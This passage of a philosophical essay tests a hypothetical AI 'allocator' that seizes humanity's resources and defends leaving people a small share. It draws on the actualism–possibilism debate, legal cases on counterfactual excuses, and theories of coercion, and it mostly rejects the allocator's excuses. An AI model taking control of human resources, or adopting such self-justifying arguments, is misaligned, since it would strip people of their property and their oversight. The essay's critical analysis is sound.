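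The obvious objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a version of the professor case in which a student will die if the professor agrees to help and then doesn't. Possibilists still have to say that the professor ought to agree. People also often make allowances for their own weaknesses. Jackson and Pargetter mention someone who knows they will drink too much tonight and so ought to arrange a taxi. Jackson and Pargetter think it absurd to say that this person shouldn't even ask whether they will drink too much.

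Possibilists can reasonably answer that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, but that *given that he won't write it*, he ought to decline. A friend who knows him well should advise him to decline, though Fred Feldman argues that this proves nothing about what Procrastinate ought to do. For example, if a child always does the opposite of what you say, and hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, you shouldn't tell the child to turn right, even though that is what the child ought to do.

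### Leaving a little, or what else?

Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism seems at first to support the allocator's defense. They hold that an agent ought to do something if what would happen if it did is better than what would happen if it didn't. If the allocator did not leave humans a little, it would take everything. So it *ought* to leave them a little, and can say that it did its duty.

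But this compares leaving a little only with not leaving a little. If we compare all three options, leaving humans alone is best, so the allocator ought to do that. Jackson and Pargetter accept both answers because they think the first comparison determines whether the agent ought to do a particular act, while the second determines what the agent ought to do at that time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difficulty with a man who could go to work, gamble at home, or kill someone at home. If he doesn't gamble, he will kill someone. It follows that he ought to gamble, although he could just go to work. The problem is that "not gambling" includes both going to work and committing murder, and we judge it by the murder. "Not leaving a little" similarly includes both leaving humans alone and taking everything.

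*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a blog post that defends actualism, describes Ralph Wedgwood's objection that an agent ought not to do something awful when they have a better option, even if they would otherwise do something worse. The post replies that this is only a dispute about words, since everyone agrees that the awful act is better than the worse one and that the agent ought to do neither. If so, the allocator can say "we ought to have left humans a little", but only in a sense compatible with "we ought to have left them alone".

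Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, thinks more is at stake. He imagines Bob, who has just lost a tennis match. Bob ought to shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that if he goes near his opponent, he will freely choose to hit him. One guru tells Bob to walk away, and another tells him to shake hands without hitting anyone. The gurus certainly seem to disagree, and it would be bizarre for the first to answer, "We weren't talking about that!" It would be just as bizarre for the allocator to say this when asked why it hadn't left humans alone.

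Jackson and Pargetter also make a point that counts more strongly against the allocator's argument. They have to explain how Procrastinate can do everything he ought, since he can't both say no and say yes. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer. He ought to say no only because he wouldn't write the review if he said yes. If he said yes and wrote it, that would no longer be true, and he would have no reason to say no. In the same way, Step 1 says that the allocator takes everything whenever it doesn't leave a little, which is true only because of the allocator's own choice and would be false if it left humans alone.

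Other actualists don't conclude that it ought to leave a little, even as an answer to a narrower question. Holly Smith, who published her early papers on the subject as Holly Goldman, shows why with a driver behind a slow truck in a tunnel who is about to change lanes illegally without speeding up. Since she is going to change lanes, it seems she should speed up, because this would disrupt the traffic less. Since she isn't going to speed up, it seems she should stay in her lane. But if she does both, she will hit the truck. Smith concludes that when we ask what an agent ought to do now, we shouldn't treat what the agent is freely doing now as fixed. We should compare complete options, and the driver's best option is to stay in her lane without speeding up.

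In the three-option case, the allocator can choose any option now. So under both Smith's view and possibilism, it should leave humans alone. An actualist like Smith could offer the allocator an excuse only if its worse choice lay in the future.

### Taking 99 today to avoid taking 100 tomorrow

Suppose the allocator can take 99 units today or leave humans alone today. If it takes 99, it will be satisfied and let humans keep the last one. If it leaves humans alone, it will freely choose to take all 100 tomorrow, and they will end up with nothing. An actualist therefore says that it ought to take 99 units today, while a possibilist says that it ought to leave humans alone on both days.

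Possibilists object that actualism excuses agents for having a bad character. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a mass murderer who will kill ten people later unless he kills one now. He could easily kill nobody, but actualists have to say that he ought to kill one. Similarly, an allocator that would otherwise take everything tomorrow ought to take 99 units today, but one that would otherwise take only 50 has no such duty, so the greedier allocator has the better excuse for robbing people.

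An actualist could say that the AI is still to blame for its greed. Baker doesn't think this is enough. He compares Bob with another player who is just as furious but controls himself and shakes hands. If only their characters mattered, they would be equally to blame, but the second player has clearly behaved better. His opponent has nothing to complain about, whereas Bob's could reasonably be annoyed.

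Baker thinks each side is right about the other's absurdities, because common-sense principles contradict each other. The first is that if we will freely do wrong in some situation, we have a decisive reason to avoid that situation. The second is that we are justified in doing what we have decisive reason to do. The third is that a wrong act doesn't become right just because we would otherwise freely do something worse. The first two imply that the allocator is justified in taking 99 units today, and the third implies that it isn't. Baker traces the conflict to an unclear idea of whether an agent's own will is part of the situation it faces.

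We don't need to settle this if the allocator can give humans control of their own resources today, so that it would be unable to take anything tomorrow. Humans would then keep all 100 units, so actualists would also say that it ought to do this. Similarly, someone who expects to get drunk tonight should hand over the car keys, and has no excuse for wrecking the neighbour's car now to avoid crashing it later. The allocator's excuse therefore works only if it can't prevent itself from taking the resources later, and a system capable of taking everything from everyone would need to explain why it can't.

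Strangely, possibilism might not require an AI allocator to hand over control. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar problem with Apathetic Andy, who can spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. He could give to charity tomorrow either way, but he will do it only if he reads Singer. Possibilism permits him to play games because playing games and then giving is one of the best things he could do. Likewise, the allocator could keep control of the resources and then take nothing, which would be as good for humans as handing control over. So possibilism permits it to keep control, even though it will then take everything. Actualists are right that an agent should take precautions against its own future choices.

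### Views in between

*Securitism* is meant to keep what is right about both views. It holds that what an agent should do depends on what it can make sure of by what it intends now. If Procrastinate would fail to write the review only because he would accept without meaning to write it, he should accept and mean it. But if he would put off writing no matter what he decided today, he should decline. Likewise, if an allocator's firm decision today to take nothing would last, the allocator ought to make that decision, and its plan to take everything tomorrow does not excuse taking 99 units now.

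If no decision today would last, and the allocator can't hand over control either, securitism does imply that it should take 99. Critics object that this still excuses agents whose vices are sufficiently entrenched. Jacob Ross, whose own view is a variant of securitism, has a different worry. Sally is a good person, but Satanists are going to kidnap and corrupt her. In five years she will be able to avoid killing anyone, but nothing she decides today can ensure that she does so. The best she can ensure today is that she kills one person instead of two. On Douglas Portmore's version of securitism, it is true today that she ought to kill one person in five years, but when the time comes she ought to kill nobody. Ross thinks that she ought to kill nobody all along. The allocator, too, could find tomorrow that it is able to leave humans alone.

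Michael McKinsey ranks obligations instead. In his example, Ben can press one of three buttons, which will kill one, two or three people respectively, or press nothing and kill nobody. His primary obligation is to press nothing. If he isn't going to do that, he has a secondary obligation to press the first button, and so on. In the three-option case, the allocator's primary obligation is to leave humans alone, and its secondary obligation is to leave them a little. If it leaves them a little, it violates one obligation rather than the two it would violate by taking everything, so it does better but still does wrong.

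Timmerman reaches a similar result with *hybridism*, a view he developed with Yishai Cohen (not G. A. Cohen). They separate what an agent is morally obliged to do from a practical "ought" that takes the agent's failings into account. Sometimes an agent ought, in the practical sense, to do something now to stop themselves doing something worse later, even though the act is still morally wrong.

Baker would rather we think of self-control as an imperfect skill, like aiming at a target. If Bob can only try to stay calm, and may fail, he has a good reason to walk away from a real risk. It would still be fair to blame him if he hit someone, because blame encourages people to improve their self-control. An AI system that had sometimes seized things against its own better judgement could have the same reason to avoid temptation. But this account doesn't fit an allocator that knows what it wants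 and intends to get it.

### Gentle murder

Most of these views say both that the allocator should take less and that it shouldn't take anything. In 1984, James Forrester showed how easily this sort of advice can lead to a contradiction. Suppose that Smith is going to murder Jones. The following all seem to be true:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
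3. Smith will murder Jones.

From 2 and 3, it seems to follow that Smith ought to murder Jones gently. But he can't murder Jones gently without murdering him. By a standard principle in the logic of obligation, if we ought to do something, we also ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. So Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts 1.

The same reasoning would give the allocator a duty to rob people. Suppose it ought not to take anything from humans, but if it does take something, it ought to take 99 units rather than 100. Suppose also that it will take something. By this reasoning, it ought to take 99 units, and therefore it ought to take something.

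One way out is to reject the standard principle, as Jackson and Pargetter do. But we would still have to say that Smith ought to murder Jones gently, which is already a bad result. The principle also matters to the wider debate, which Cohen and Timmerman's *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism* traces back to an argument about the logic of obligation that was meant to show that utilitarianism is incoherent.

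It is better to stop the argument earlier, at the step from 2 and 3. Baker quotes a similar example from Lloyd Humberstone, in which you are going to stab the person next to you because they irritate you, and you are wondering whether to use a long knife or a short one. Given that you are going to stab them, you ought to use the short one. But it doesn't follow that you ought to stab them with the short knife, because you could put both knives down.

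If 2 doesn't mean that Smith ought to murder gently once it is true that he will murder, it might mean that he ought to *either refrain from murder or murder gently*. He can comply with this by going home. But this reading doesn't explain why murdering gently is better than murdering brutally, because if Smith ought to refrain from murder, then by the standard principle he also ought to either refrain or murder *brutally*.

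Logicians therefore often rank the possibilities instead. "If Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently" then means that he does it gently in the best of the possibilities *in which he murders Jones*. For the allocator, the ranking from best to worst is leaving humans alone, leaving a little, and taking all. Leaving a little is better than taking all, so "if you take, take less" is true. But leaving humans alone is better still, so this doesn't support "taking less is permissible". To reach that conclusion, the allocator would have to remove its best option from the list, and the only reason it could give in the three-option case is that it isn't going to choose that option.

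The conditional rule is still worth having. Humans who couldn't stop an allocator would be right to beg it to leave them 1 unit, and engineers might sensibly train an AI system to spare people if it ever seized control. Neither group would be giving it permission to take the rest or seize control. An allocator that later said it had followed their instructions would be ignoring that those instructions were conditional.

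## What do courts do when a wrongdoer says it would have done worse?

Courts often hear excuses like the allocator's, and they usually start with the *but for* test. A person suing for negligence must show that the damage would not have happened but for the defendant's negligence. A speech published by the UK Supreme Court (2017) illustrates the test with a 1968 case in which a colleague poisoned three nightwatchmen and a hospital doctor negligently sent them home. One died, and his widow lost her claim because the poison would have killed him even with proper treatment.

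This closely resembles step 2 of the allocator's argument, since both depend on whether the person would have been better off otherwise. But the court asked what would have happened if the doctor had done his job, not what that particular doctor would have done if he hadn't sent the men home. The difference matters when defendants say they would otherwise have done something else wrong.

### The doctor who did not come

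In January 1984, two-year-old Patrick Bolitho was in a London hospital with croup. *Bolitho V. City and Hackney Health Authority* (Spencer, 1998) describes two episodes in which he had serious trouble breathing. Each time the ward sister called the registrar, a senior doctor, who didn't come. In a third episode, his breathing and heart stopped. It took nine or ten minutes to revive him, and by then he had catastrophic brain damage. He later died.

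The registrar was plainly negligent in not coming or sending someone else. But only a breathing tube, put in before the third episode, would have saved Patrick. She testified that she would not have used one even if she had come, and the trial judge believed her. Her negligence therefore seemed to have made no difference, but only because she herself would have decided against the tube.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in 1997 that this wasn't enough to clear her. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that defendants can't escape liability by arguing that they would have caused the same damage through a later breach of duty. So the court also had to decide whether not using the tube would have been negligent. Five experts thought any competent doctor would have used it, but three disagreed. The judge couldn't call their view unreasonable, because inserting the tube meant anaesthetising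 a small child, which has its own risks. The family therefore lost, even though the House of Lords accepted the principle they needed.

In *Joyce v Merton, Sutton and Wandsworth Health Authority* (1996), Lord Justice Hobhouse said in the Court of Appeal that patients in this position win by proving that they would have avoided the injury if proper care had *continued*.

If the allocator had a duty not to take humans' units, its excuse fails under this principle. Taking all 100 would have broken the same duty as taking 99, so a court would compare the 1 unit humans have with the 100 they would have had if the allocator had kept to its duty throughout. The allocator might be honest about its plan, but that would not help it. The registrar was honest too, and as Spencer explains, her answer would have been irrelevant if leaving out the tube had been negligent.

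Spencer also thinks the law should have given the parents more help. Because of the registrar's negligence, nobody knows what she would have found if she had examined Patrick. Spencer would have courts presume that every unknown finding favoured using the tube, as long as this fits the known facts. He bases this on an old case in which a chimney sweep found a jewel and took it to a jeweller, who removed the stone and refused to give it back. The judge told the jury to assume the stone was of the finest quality unless the jeweller produced it.

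The House of Lords didn't adopt Spencer's presumption, but the presumption would help humans with a recurring problem. They can't prove what they would have made of their 100 units over a century, because the allocator took the units. Under Spencer's approach, that uncertainty would count against the allocator.

### One pound for unlawful detention

Defendants do better when the alternative they cite would have been lawful. Between 2006 and 2008, the Home Office detained two foreign nationals, Mr Lumba and Mr Mighty, who had finished their prison sentences and were facing deportation. It did so under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. But it could have detained them lawfully under the published policy, according to the UK Constitutional Law Association's *Lumba v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011).

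In the UK Supreme Court's judgment, Lord Dyson held that the Home Secretary was still liable for falsely imprisoning the men, even if she showed that she "could and would" have made a lawful decision to detain them. Three of the nine judges disagreed. But Lord Dyson also thought it inevitable that the men would have been detained under a lawful policy, so they had lost nothing that called for compensation. The court set damages at £1, with a different three judges dissenting on the amount, according to the UK Supreme Court (2011) press summary.

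To reach this figure, Lord Dyson had to reject an earlier decision about a man called Roberts. The law required the police to review his detention at 5.25 a.m., but they didn't until 7.45. They would have kept him in custody even if they had held the review on time. The Court of Appeal upheld an award of £500, because Lord Justice Clarke thought the wrong was the detention itself, and without it Roberts would have been free for those two hours and twenty minutes. Lord Dyson answered that without the wrong, the police would have held the review on time and kept him in custody lawfully.

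Both judges applied a but-for test to the same facts. Clarke asked what would have happened with no detention at all, much as the do-nothing account would. Dyson removed only what made the detention unlawful, and so asked what would have happened if it had been lawful. He objected that, under Clarke's method, someone who would have stayed in a cell anyway would get the same award as someone who would have gone home.

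Lord Dyson's reasoning could also limit an allocator's damages to a nominal sum such as £1. Suppose the law allows it to collect 99 units in tax as long as it publishes the rules first, and it collects them without doing so. On that reasoning, it has acted unlawfully but owes humans next to nothing. In the three-option case, however, it can show only that it *would* have taken everything, not that it lawfully *could* have.

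### The same decision anyway

American courts have a similar rule for employers with mixed motives. Doyle, an untenured Ohio teacher, told a radio station about his school's memo on teachers' dress. The school board then declined to renew his contract, citing the call and an obscene gesture he had made at students. He had also argued with cafeteria staff. A trial court ordered the board to rehire him because the call was protected speech and had played a substantial part in the decision.

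The US Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977) set that order aside. Once an employee shows that protected speech helped motivate the employer's decision, the employer can still win by proving that it would probably have made the same decision without the speech. The court reasoned that speaking out should not leave a teacher worse off, but it also should not save the job of a teacher whom the board would have let go anyway.

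In US discrimination law, *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989, in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*) let employers avoid liability completely by proving that they would have made the same decision without considering the employee's sex. The *Civil Rights Act of 1991* made discrimination unlawful even if it was only one of several motives. An employer that proves it would have done the same thing anyway now avoids damages and doesn't have to reinstate anyone, but the defence "does not absolve it of liability" (D.C. Circuit, 2007, quoting earlier decisions). A court can still declare that the employer broke the law and make it pay legal fees.

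This wouldn't help an allocator that took 99 units out of contempt for humans and says it would have taken them anyway to build computers. Doyle's board was free to let him go for other reasons, but wanting to build computers doesn't give anyone a right to other people's property.

| Dispute | What the defendant says it would have done | Lawful? | Result if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolitho | Come, but not used the tube | Yes | Not liable |
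| Bolitho, if leaving out the tube had been negligent | The same | No | Liable for the damage |
| Lumba | Detained the men under the published policy | Yes | Liable, but owes £1 |
| Doyle | Let him go for other reasons | Yes | No reinstatement or damages |
| Discrimination since 1991 | Made the same decision for lawful reasons | Yes | Broke the law, but owes no damages |
| Three-option case, if humans own the 100 units | Taken everything | No | Liable for 99 units |

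The table covers only what the *defendant* would have done, and courts have other rules for damage that someone else would have caused. Even in the cases it covers, a lawful alternative sometimes defeats the whole claim and sometimes only reduces what the defendant owes.

### Defendants who create their own excuse

Sometimes a defendant's excuse is true because of something the defendant did. In the 1920s, Poland seized a factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia from two German companies. When Germany sought compensation for them, Poland argued that the companies should have gone to other tribunals. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) disagreed. A treaty required notice and a hearing before any seizure, and Poland had skipped both. The court called it a generally accepted principle that one party can't rely on the other's failure to use a remedy if it illegally prevented the other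 from using that remedy.

Likewise, an allocator that has illegally shut down the courts can't object that humans never sued. But if humans had freely handed over their power stations and then forgotten how to run them, the principle wouldn't obviously apply, because no illegal act would have stopped them from learning.

Criminal law has a harder version of the problem. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, imagines a man who starts a forest fire so that he will have an excuse to burn his enemy's farm. Once the fire threatens a town, burning the farm as a firebreak is the right thing to do. Some American states would deny him any defence because he caused the emergency. Robinson objects that this rule gives him less reason to save the town, and that if a neighbour burned the same field with him, only the neighbour would be acting lawfully.

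If a man starts a fire in order to destroy a farm, Robinson would let him keep the defence for burning the farm but punish him for starting the fire with that purpose. Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, agrees that an innocent later act does not affect guilt for the earlier one. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, says that most theorists take this approach but that the criminal law mostly bars the defence.

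This suits an allocator that sabotages a dam and then has to spend 99 of the humans' units on repairs to save the last one. Humans should want it to make the repairs, and they can hold it responsible for the sabotage and everything that followed. An allocator that made itself unable to leave humans alone could likewise be held responsible for disabling itself. Robinson complains that courts sometimes miss this. In an 1879 Kentucky case, a man who knew he became violent when woken went to sleep in a hotel's public room with a deadly weapon and killed someone. The court thought he deserved some punishment for going to sleep there armed, but knew of no law that allowed it.

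In the three-option case, the allocator doesn't even have the arsonist's excuse. By the time the arsonist burns the farm, he can no longer stop the fire, but the allocator can still decide not to take everything.

### Is this about harm or about who pays?

If courts used only the counterfactual comparative account, it wouldn't matter whether the alternative was lawful. Patrick would have suffered the same brain damage whether withholding the tube was reasonable or negligent, but his family's claim depended on which it was. So the rule in Bolitho must rest on something besides what would have happened to him.

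Perhaps courts use a *moralised baseline*, which compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had done its duty. Immerman's dog example counts against defining harm this way, but the baseline works better as a rule about compensation, because we can then say that the parent who threw the rock harmed the dog but owes its owner nothing.

Courts also have a practical reason to ignore unlawful alternatives. Otherwise, a thief could reduce the damages he owed by planning a bigger theft.

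The American cases also suggest that much of this is policy. In 1991 Congress changed what employers could gain from the same proof, although discrimination still affected people in the same way. Retaliation claims follow yet another rule. As a dissent in a 2013 US Supreme Court case explains, workers who say their employer punished them for complaining lose unless they show that it would not otherwise have acted against them. Harm is unlikely to work differently in discrimination and retaliation claims.

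Lumba is harder to explain by policy alone, because Lord Dyson said the men had suffered no *loss*. But they had lost their freedom, and an award of £1 seems defensible only because the state was entitled to detain them. If nobody had been entitled to, it would be hard to say they had lost nothing just because the Home Office would have detained them anyway.

### If no law governs the allocator

An allocator powerful enough to take everything might not be subject to any law. It could then argue that taking everything would not have been unlawful, so its alternative should be treated like the one in Lumba. Hobbes would have some sympathy with this argument, since he thought that nothing is unjust where there is no government.

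But if no law forbids taking 100 units, presumably none forbids taking 99, so the allocator has no legal liability to excuse. It needs an excuse only if it had some duty, perhaps a moral one, not to take the 99. Almost any such duty would also forbid taking 100, so the excuse would fail for the same reason as in Bolitho. The exception would be an allocator that was entitled to everything but went about taking it in the wrong way, as the Home Office did with the two men. That allocator would have to show where its entitlement came from.

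An allocator shouldn't be able to justify a seizure just by passing a law in its own favour. Poland seized the factory under its own statutes, and a local court had ordered the land register to list the Polish Treasury as the owner, but the international court held that applying those statutes itself breached the treaty. The court could rule this way because Poland had signed the treaty and accepted the court's jurisdiction. An allocator that controlled every government might never have signed such a treaty or accepted any court's jurisdiction.

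## Is leaving humans a share an offer or a threat?

The Athenians told the people of Melos to pay tribute and keep their land, or be destroyed. An allocator could similarly tell humans to accept 1 unit or get none. If they accept, the allocator can say that humans agreed, which it can't say in the three-option case.

How much that agreement counts for depends on whether the proposal was an offer or a threat. Someone who hands money to a gunman can later demand it back, unlike someone who buys bread from a baker. Philosophers discuss this difference in their work on *coercion*, which usually means using force or threats to control what someone does. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, lists three conclusions that people tend to draw when A has coerced B: that A acted wrongly unless there was a strong justification, that others shouldn't hold B fully responsible for giving in, and that they shouldn't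 hold B to any promise or consent that A obtained this way. If the allocator coerced humans, their agreement to the deal counts for very little.

Threats and offers are hard to tell apart because in both, one person will do something if and only if the other does something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example of "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The usual solution is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. The robber's victim will be hurt if she keeps her valuables, when normally she could keep them safely, so this is a threat. A travel agent's customer will get no holiday if he doesn't pay, but he wouldn't normally get a free one anyway, so this is an offer.

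When the allocator says "accept 1 unit or have none", the result humans like less is having none. The test therefore compares having none with the baseline, so the size of the share doesn't matter. If humans would otherwise have kept 100 units, "accept 90 units or have none" is also a threat. The allocator's argument only compares 1 unit with none, which leaves out the baseline.

The baseline could also lie between the two results. Suppose humans expected the allocator to leave them half a unit. They are better off than expected if they accept and worse off if they refuse. Some philosophers call this mix of offer and threat a "throffer", and it counts as a threat under the usual test.

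### The slave-owner's bargain

Most of the modern debate goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". His baseline for telling threats from offers is the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either what we predict will happen or what we think people ought to do.

Nozick shows the difference with a slave-owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave now does a certain task. Compared with the predicted baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal, this is an offer, because the slave would otherwise be beaten. Compared with the moralised baseline, where everyone does what morality requires, it is a threat, because nobody would own or beat him.

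Nozick thinks the owner is making a threat, but he doesn't always choose the moralised baseline. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer usually sells an addict a dose for $20. One day the dealer also demands that the addict do a disagreeable task. If morality requires the dealer not to sell drugs at all, the new terms are no worse than the moralised baseline. But Nozick calls this a threat too, because the addict could have expected to get the dose for $20. He says that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers, which is the moralised baseline for the slave and the predicted one for the addict.

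The allocator would otherwise take everything, so the predicted baseline is 0 units. If humans have a right to their 100 units, the moralised baseline is 100. Humans would prefer the moralised baseline, so "accept 1 unit or have none" is a threat under Nozick's rule.

The allocator may not be entitled to a predicted baseline of 0. Unlike the slave-owner, who has a long record of beatings, an allocator that has only just gained power has no record of taking everything. Humans have always kept their 100 units, so anyone predicting from the past would expect them to keep those units. Only someone who knew the allocator's plans would predict 0. But if the allocator robbed humans for long enough, a prediction from the past would also fall to 0, just as a default based on what people expect would.

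### Should the recipient's preference decide?

Nozick's rule gives the right answer for the slave, but it is hard to see why preferences should settle the matter. Kiener reports in *Coercion* that Daniel Lyons criticised this part of the account, while Joel Feinberg criticised Nozick's understanding of the baselines.

Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the two baselines differ. If they matter then, perhaps they should always matter. But customers would like free electricity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so on Gorr's view a company that proposes to cut off people who don't pay seems to be coercing them. Humans might similarly prefer that the allocator give them 200 units of its own, but that wouldn't turn every smaller gift into a threat.

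Ordinary price rises also pose a problem. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick's essay, gives the example of a shop that raises the price of its bread after charging 10 lira for a year. Customers could have expected to pay 10 lira, and would certainly prefer it, but the shop is only making them a worse offer, not threatening them.

Feinberg dropped baselines and looked at the pressure on the person who has to choose. In his best-known example, a millionaire will pay for life-saving treatment for a poor woman's child only if she has sex with him. He didn't make the child ill, and if we consider only whether the child can survive, his proposal leaves her better off. Feinberg still thinks the proposal coerces her, because refusing would have a consequence she can't accept.

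On this view, humans facing starvation would have a good case against the allocator, whatever it would otherwise have done. But they would face the same pressure if an asteroid had destroyed their resources and a stranger would share food only on harsh terms. Feinberg's account also implies that very tempting offers can coerce people, and so can trivial threats if the victim is frightened enough, as in his example of a person with a terrible fear of being patted on the back. The account explains why humans might give in, but it doesn't distinguish an allocator that caused their desperation from one that found them already desperate.

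### Taking the allocator out of the picture

Harry Frankfurt's comparison handles the bread shop case better. He compares the customers' situation with what it would have been if the proposer had never intervened, a baseline that a second handout, *Coercion* (2026), calls the *subtraction baseline*. A shop that raises its prices leaves its customers no worse off than if it had never sold them anything, so it is making an offer.

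Without the allocator, humans would have kept 100 units, so its proposal is a threat. This is close to the do-nothing account of harm, and it likewise depends on how much of the situation we remove. If we remove only the proposal, the allocator takes everything and the baseline is 0 again. By that reasoning, a mugger who asks for his victim's wallet is making her an offer if he would otherwise have shot her without a word. To count his demand as a threat, we have to remove the mugger as well as the demand.

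Frankfurt adds that refusing to help someone can sometimes be a threat, if the proposer has that person "in his power". This requires that the person can't easily get what they need elsewhere, that they will become much worse off without it, and that the proposer demands an unfair price. Suppose an allocator runs the only working power stations, and says it will keep the lights on if humans hand over 99 of their 100 units. The first two conditions hold. Frankfurt's example of someone who escapes this kind of power is a traveller with magic seven-league boots, who can leave when a robber demands his money. A town with its own generators would be in a similar position.

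The third condition is harder to apply because we need to know what price would be fair. Zimmerman also doubts that coercion always involves taking improper advantage of someone. He borrows an example from Lyons in which a donor has supported a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor doesn't owe the college anything, and the demand may be just, but the threat is still coercive.

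Frankfurt uses "coercion" more strictly than most people do. If a victim hands over a wallet because it seems sensible, Frankfurt calls this duress, and the victim is still responsible for the decision. He calls it coercion only when the victim acts on a desire that they can't resist and don't want to act on. Humans who calmly work out that 1 unit is better than none would not be coerced in this sense. But Frankfurt is asking whether the humans are responsible for accepting, which leaves open what the allocator is responsible for.

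### Two pharmacists

Alan Wertheimer uses a moralised baseline in his 1987 book *Coercion*. He counts a proposal as a threat if the proposer will make people who refuse worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights. The threat coerces them only if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in.

Garnett illustrates the first part with two of Wertheimer's cases. In one, a private pharmacist charges B a reasonable $50 for medicine that B urgently needs. In the other, the pharmacist works for a public service that provides the medicine free, and demands a $50 bribe for it. B has to pay $50 or go without in both cases, but it seems that B could fairly ask for the money back only in the second, because B had a right to the medicine there.

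The allocator's proposal, "Accept 1 unit or have none", could resemble either pharmacist's. If humans had a right to all 100 units, the allocator is like the corrupt pharmacist, demanding something in return for a small part of what it already owed them. If it made the unit itself and owed humans nothing, it is like the private pharmacist.

Wertheimer's second test gives an odd result when the share is tiny. Zimmerman similarly requires that giving in be much better for the victim than refusing. He is unsure whether someone who demands $199 not to throw ink on your $200 blazer is coercing you, since you lose about the same either way. Likewise, if the allocator proposes to leave humans a share too small to be of any use, they lose practically nothing by refusing. This allocator takes more from them than one that leaves enough to live on, but it puts less pressure on them to agree, so coercion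 can't be their only complaint.

Zimmerman's main objection to moralised tests is that they require us to settle the important question too early. He was writing about whether employers coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve. If the answer depends on whether capitalism is just, we have to decide that first, and afterwards hardly anyone will care whether to call the wages coercive. He thinks people on both sides of that argument are really disagreeing about freedom. A robbery victim who hands over her money does what she most wants to do in the circumstances, but she didn't want to have to choose between her money and her life. Humans could say the same about choosing between 1 unit and none.

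### Two factories on an island

Zimmerman therefore looks for a test that doesn't mention rights. He accepts that the slave-owner is making an offer, since the slave prefers the task to the beating he would otherwise get. But he thinks some offers are coercive. For an offer to be coercive, the recipient must strongly prefer to have started in some other feasible situation, and the proposer must be actively preventing him from being in it. The slave's case meets these conditions, because he would much rather be free and his owner is stopping him.

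To defend the last condition, Zimmerman tells a story about an island with two factories. A, who owns one of them, kidnaps Q, takes him to the island and leaves him on the beach. All the jobs in A's factory are much worse than those Q could get on the mainland. The next day, A tells Q that he won't let him starve if Q takes one of these jobs. B owns the other factory, where the jobs are just as bad, and had nothing to do with the kidnapping. In another version of the story, B reaches Q before A does and makes him the same proposal.

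Zimmerman grants that both men make Q a genuine offer, since even a terrible job is better than starving, and that both exploit him. But only A coerces him, because A is the reason Q can't look for work on the mainland. If the wages are unfair, both men wrong Q by offering them, but A also wrongs him by putting him in a position where he has to consider them.

Q would be just as stuck if a storm had washed him ashore. Frankfurt makes a similar point about a traveller who must take the right-hand path because an avalanche will otherwise kill him. He thinks the traveller is equally free whether a person is threatening to start the avalanche or it will start naturally. Zimmerman can agree, because he is asking who, if anyone, *made* Q unfree, and in the storm case no one did.

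An allocator that takes humans' 100 units and then proposes to let them have 1 is in A's position. Humans would strongly prefer to have kept all 100, which was feasible, but the allocator is preventing it. The allocator also resembles a dictator in one of Lyons's examples, who takes away his subjects' civil rights and then gradually returns them as rewards for disagreeable work. Each reward makes the subjects better off than the day before, but Zimmerman counts the dictator's offers as coercive because he created the shortage of rights that makes the offers attractive.

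The allocator might say that leaving humans with 100 units wasn't feasible because it would have had to give up too much. Zimmerman allows this excuse only to someone who is merely failing to help. B could reasonably mention the burden of taking Q back to the mainland. The slave-owner can't say that freeing his slave is unfeasible because he would lose money, and an allocator that is keeping people from their own resources can't use that excuse either.

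Someone can prevent another person from having something without theft or kidnapping. Zimmerman considers a person who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges a sick man an outrageous price for it. He is inclined to call this coercive. If all the other penicillin had been destroyed through no fault of the seller, Zimmerman would call the same price exploitative but not coercive. An allocator could similarly buy up all the farmland from willing sellers and then ask for almost everything people have in return for food.

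It is less clear whether the allocator must have intended to put humans in a weak position. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who charge a suspect with trafficking heroin and later let him plead guilty to a lesser charge. The first believes the original charge and only afterwards thinks of offering a deal in return for evidence. The second has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman feels that only the second prosecutor coerces the suspect, but he isn't sure that intention always matters. If it does, an allocator that took 99 units to build computers, and only later noticed how useful the last unit would be in negotiations, might have a partial defence.

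Perhaps it is misleading to call any of these *offers* coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that any coercion lies in whatever the proposer did to keep the other person from a better position. On this view, A coerced Q by kidnapping him and leaving him on an island, not by later offering him the job. Humans could accept this correction without giving up much, since their main complaint was about the 99 units.

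### Are humans preventing the allocator from having their units?

The allocator could try to apply Zimmerman's test to humans instead. It would strongly prefer to start with all 100 units, and humans are preventing this by keeping them.

A respectable argument supports this. The American law professor Robert Hale argued in 1923 that property is a form of coercion, because owners can call on the state to keep everyone else out. If so, moving property from one group to another changes who coerces whom but not how much coercion there is. An allocator that leaves humans alone would then be living under their coercion, and one that takes everything would merely have swapped places with them.

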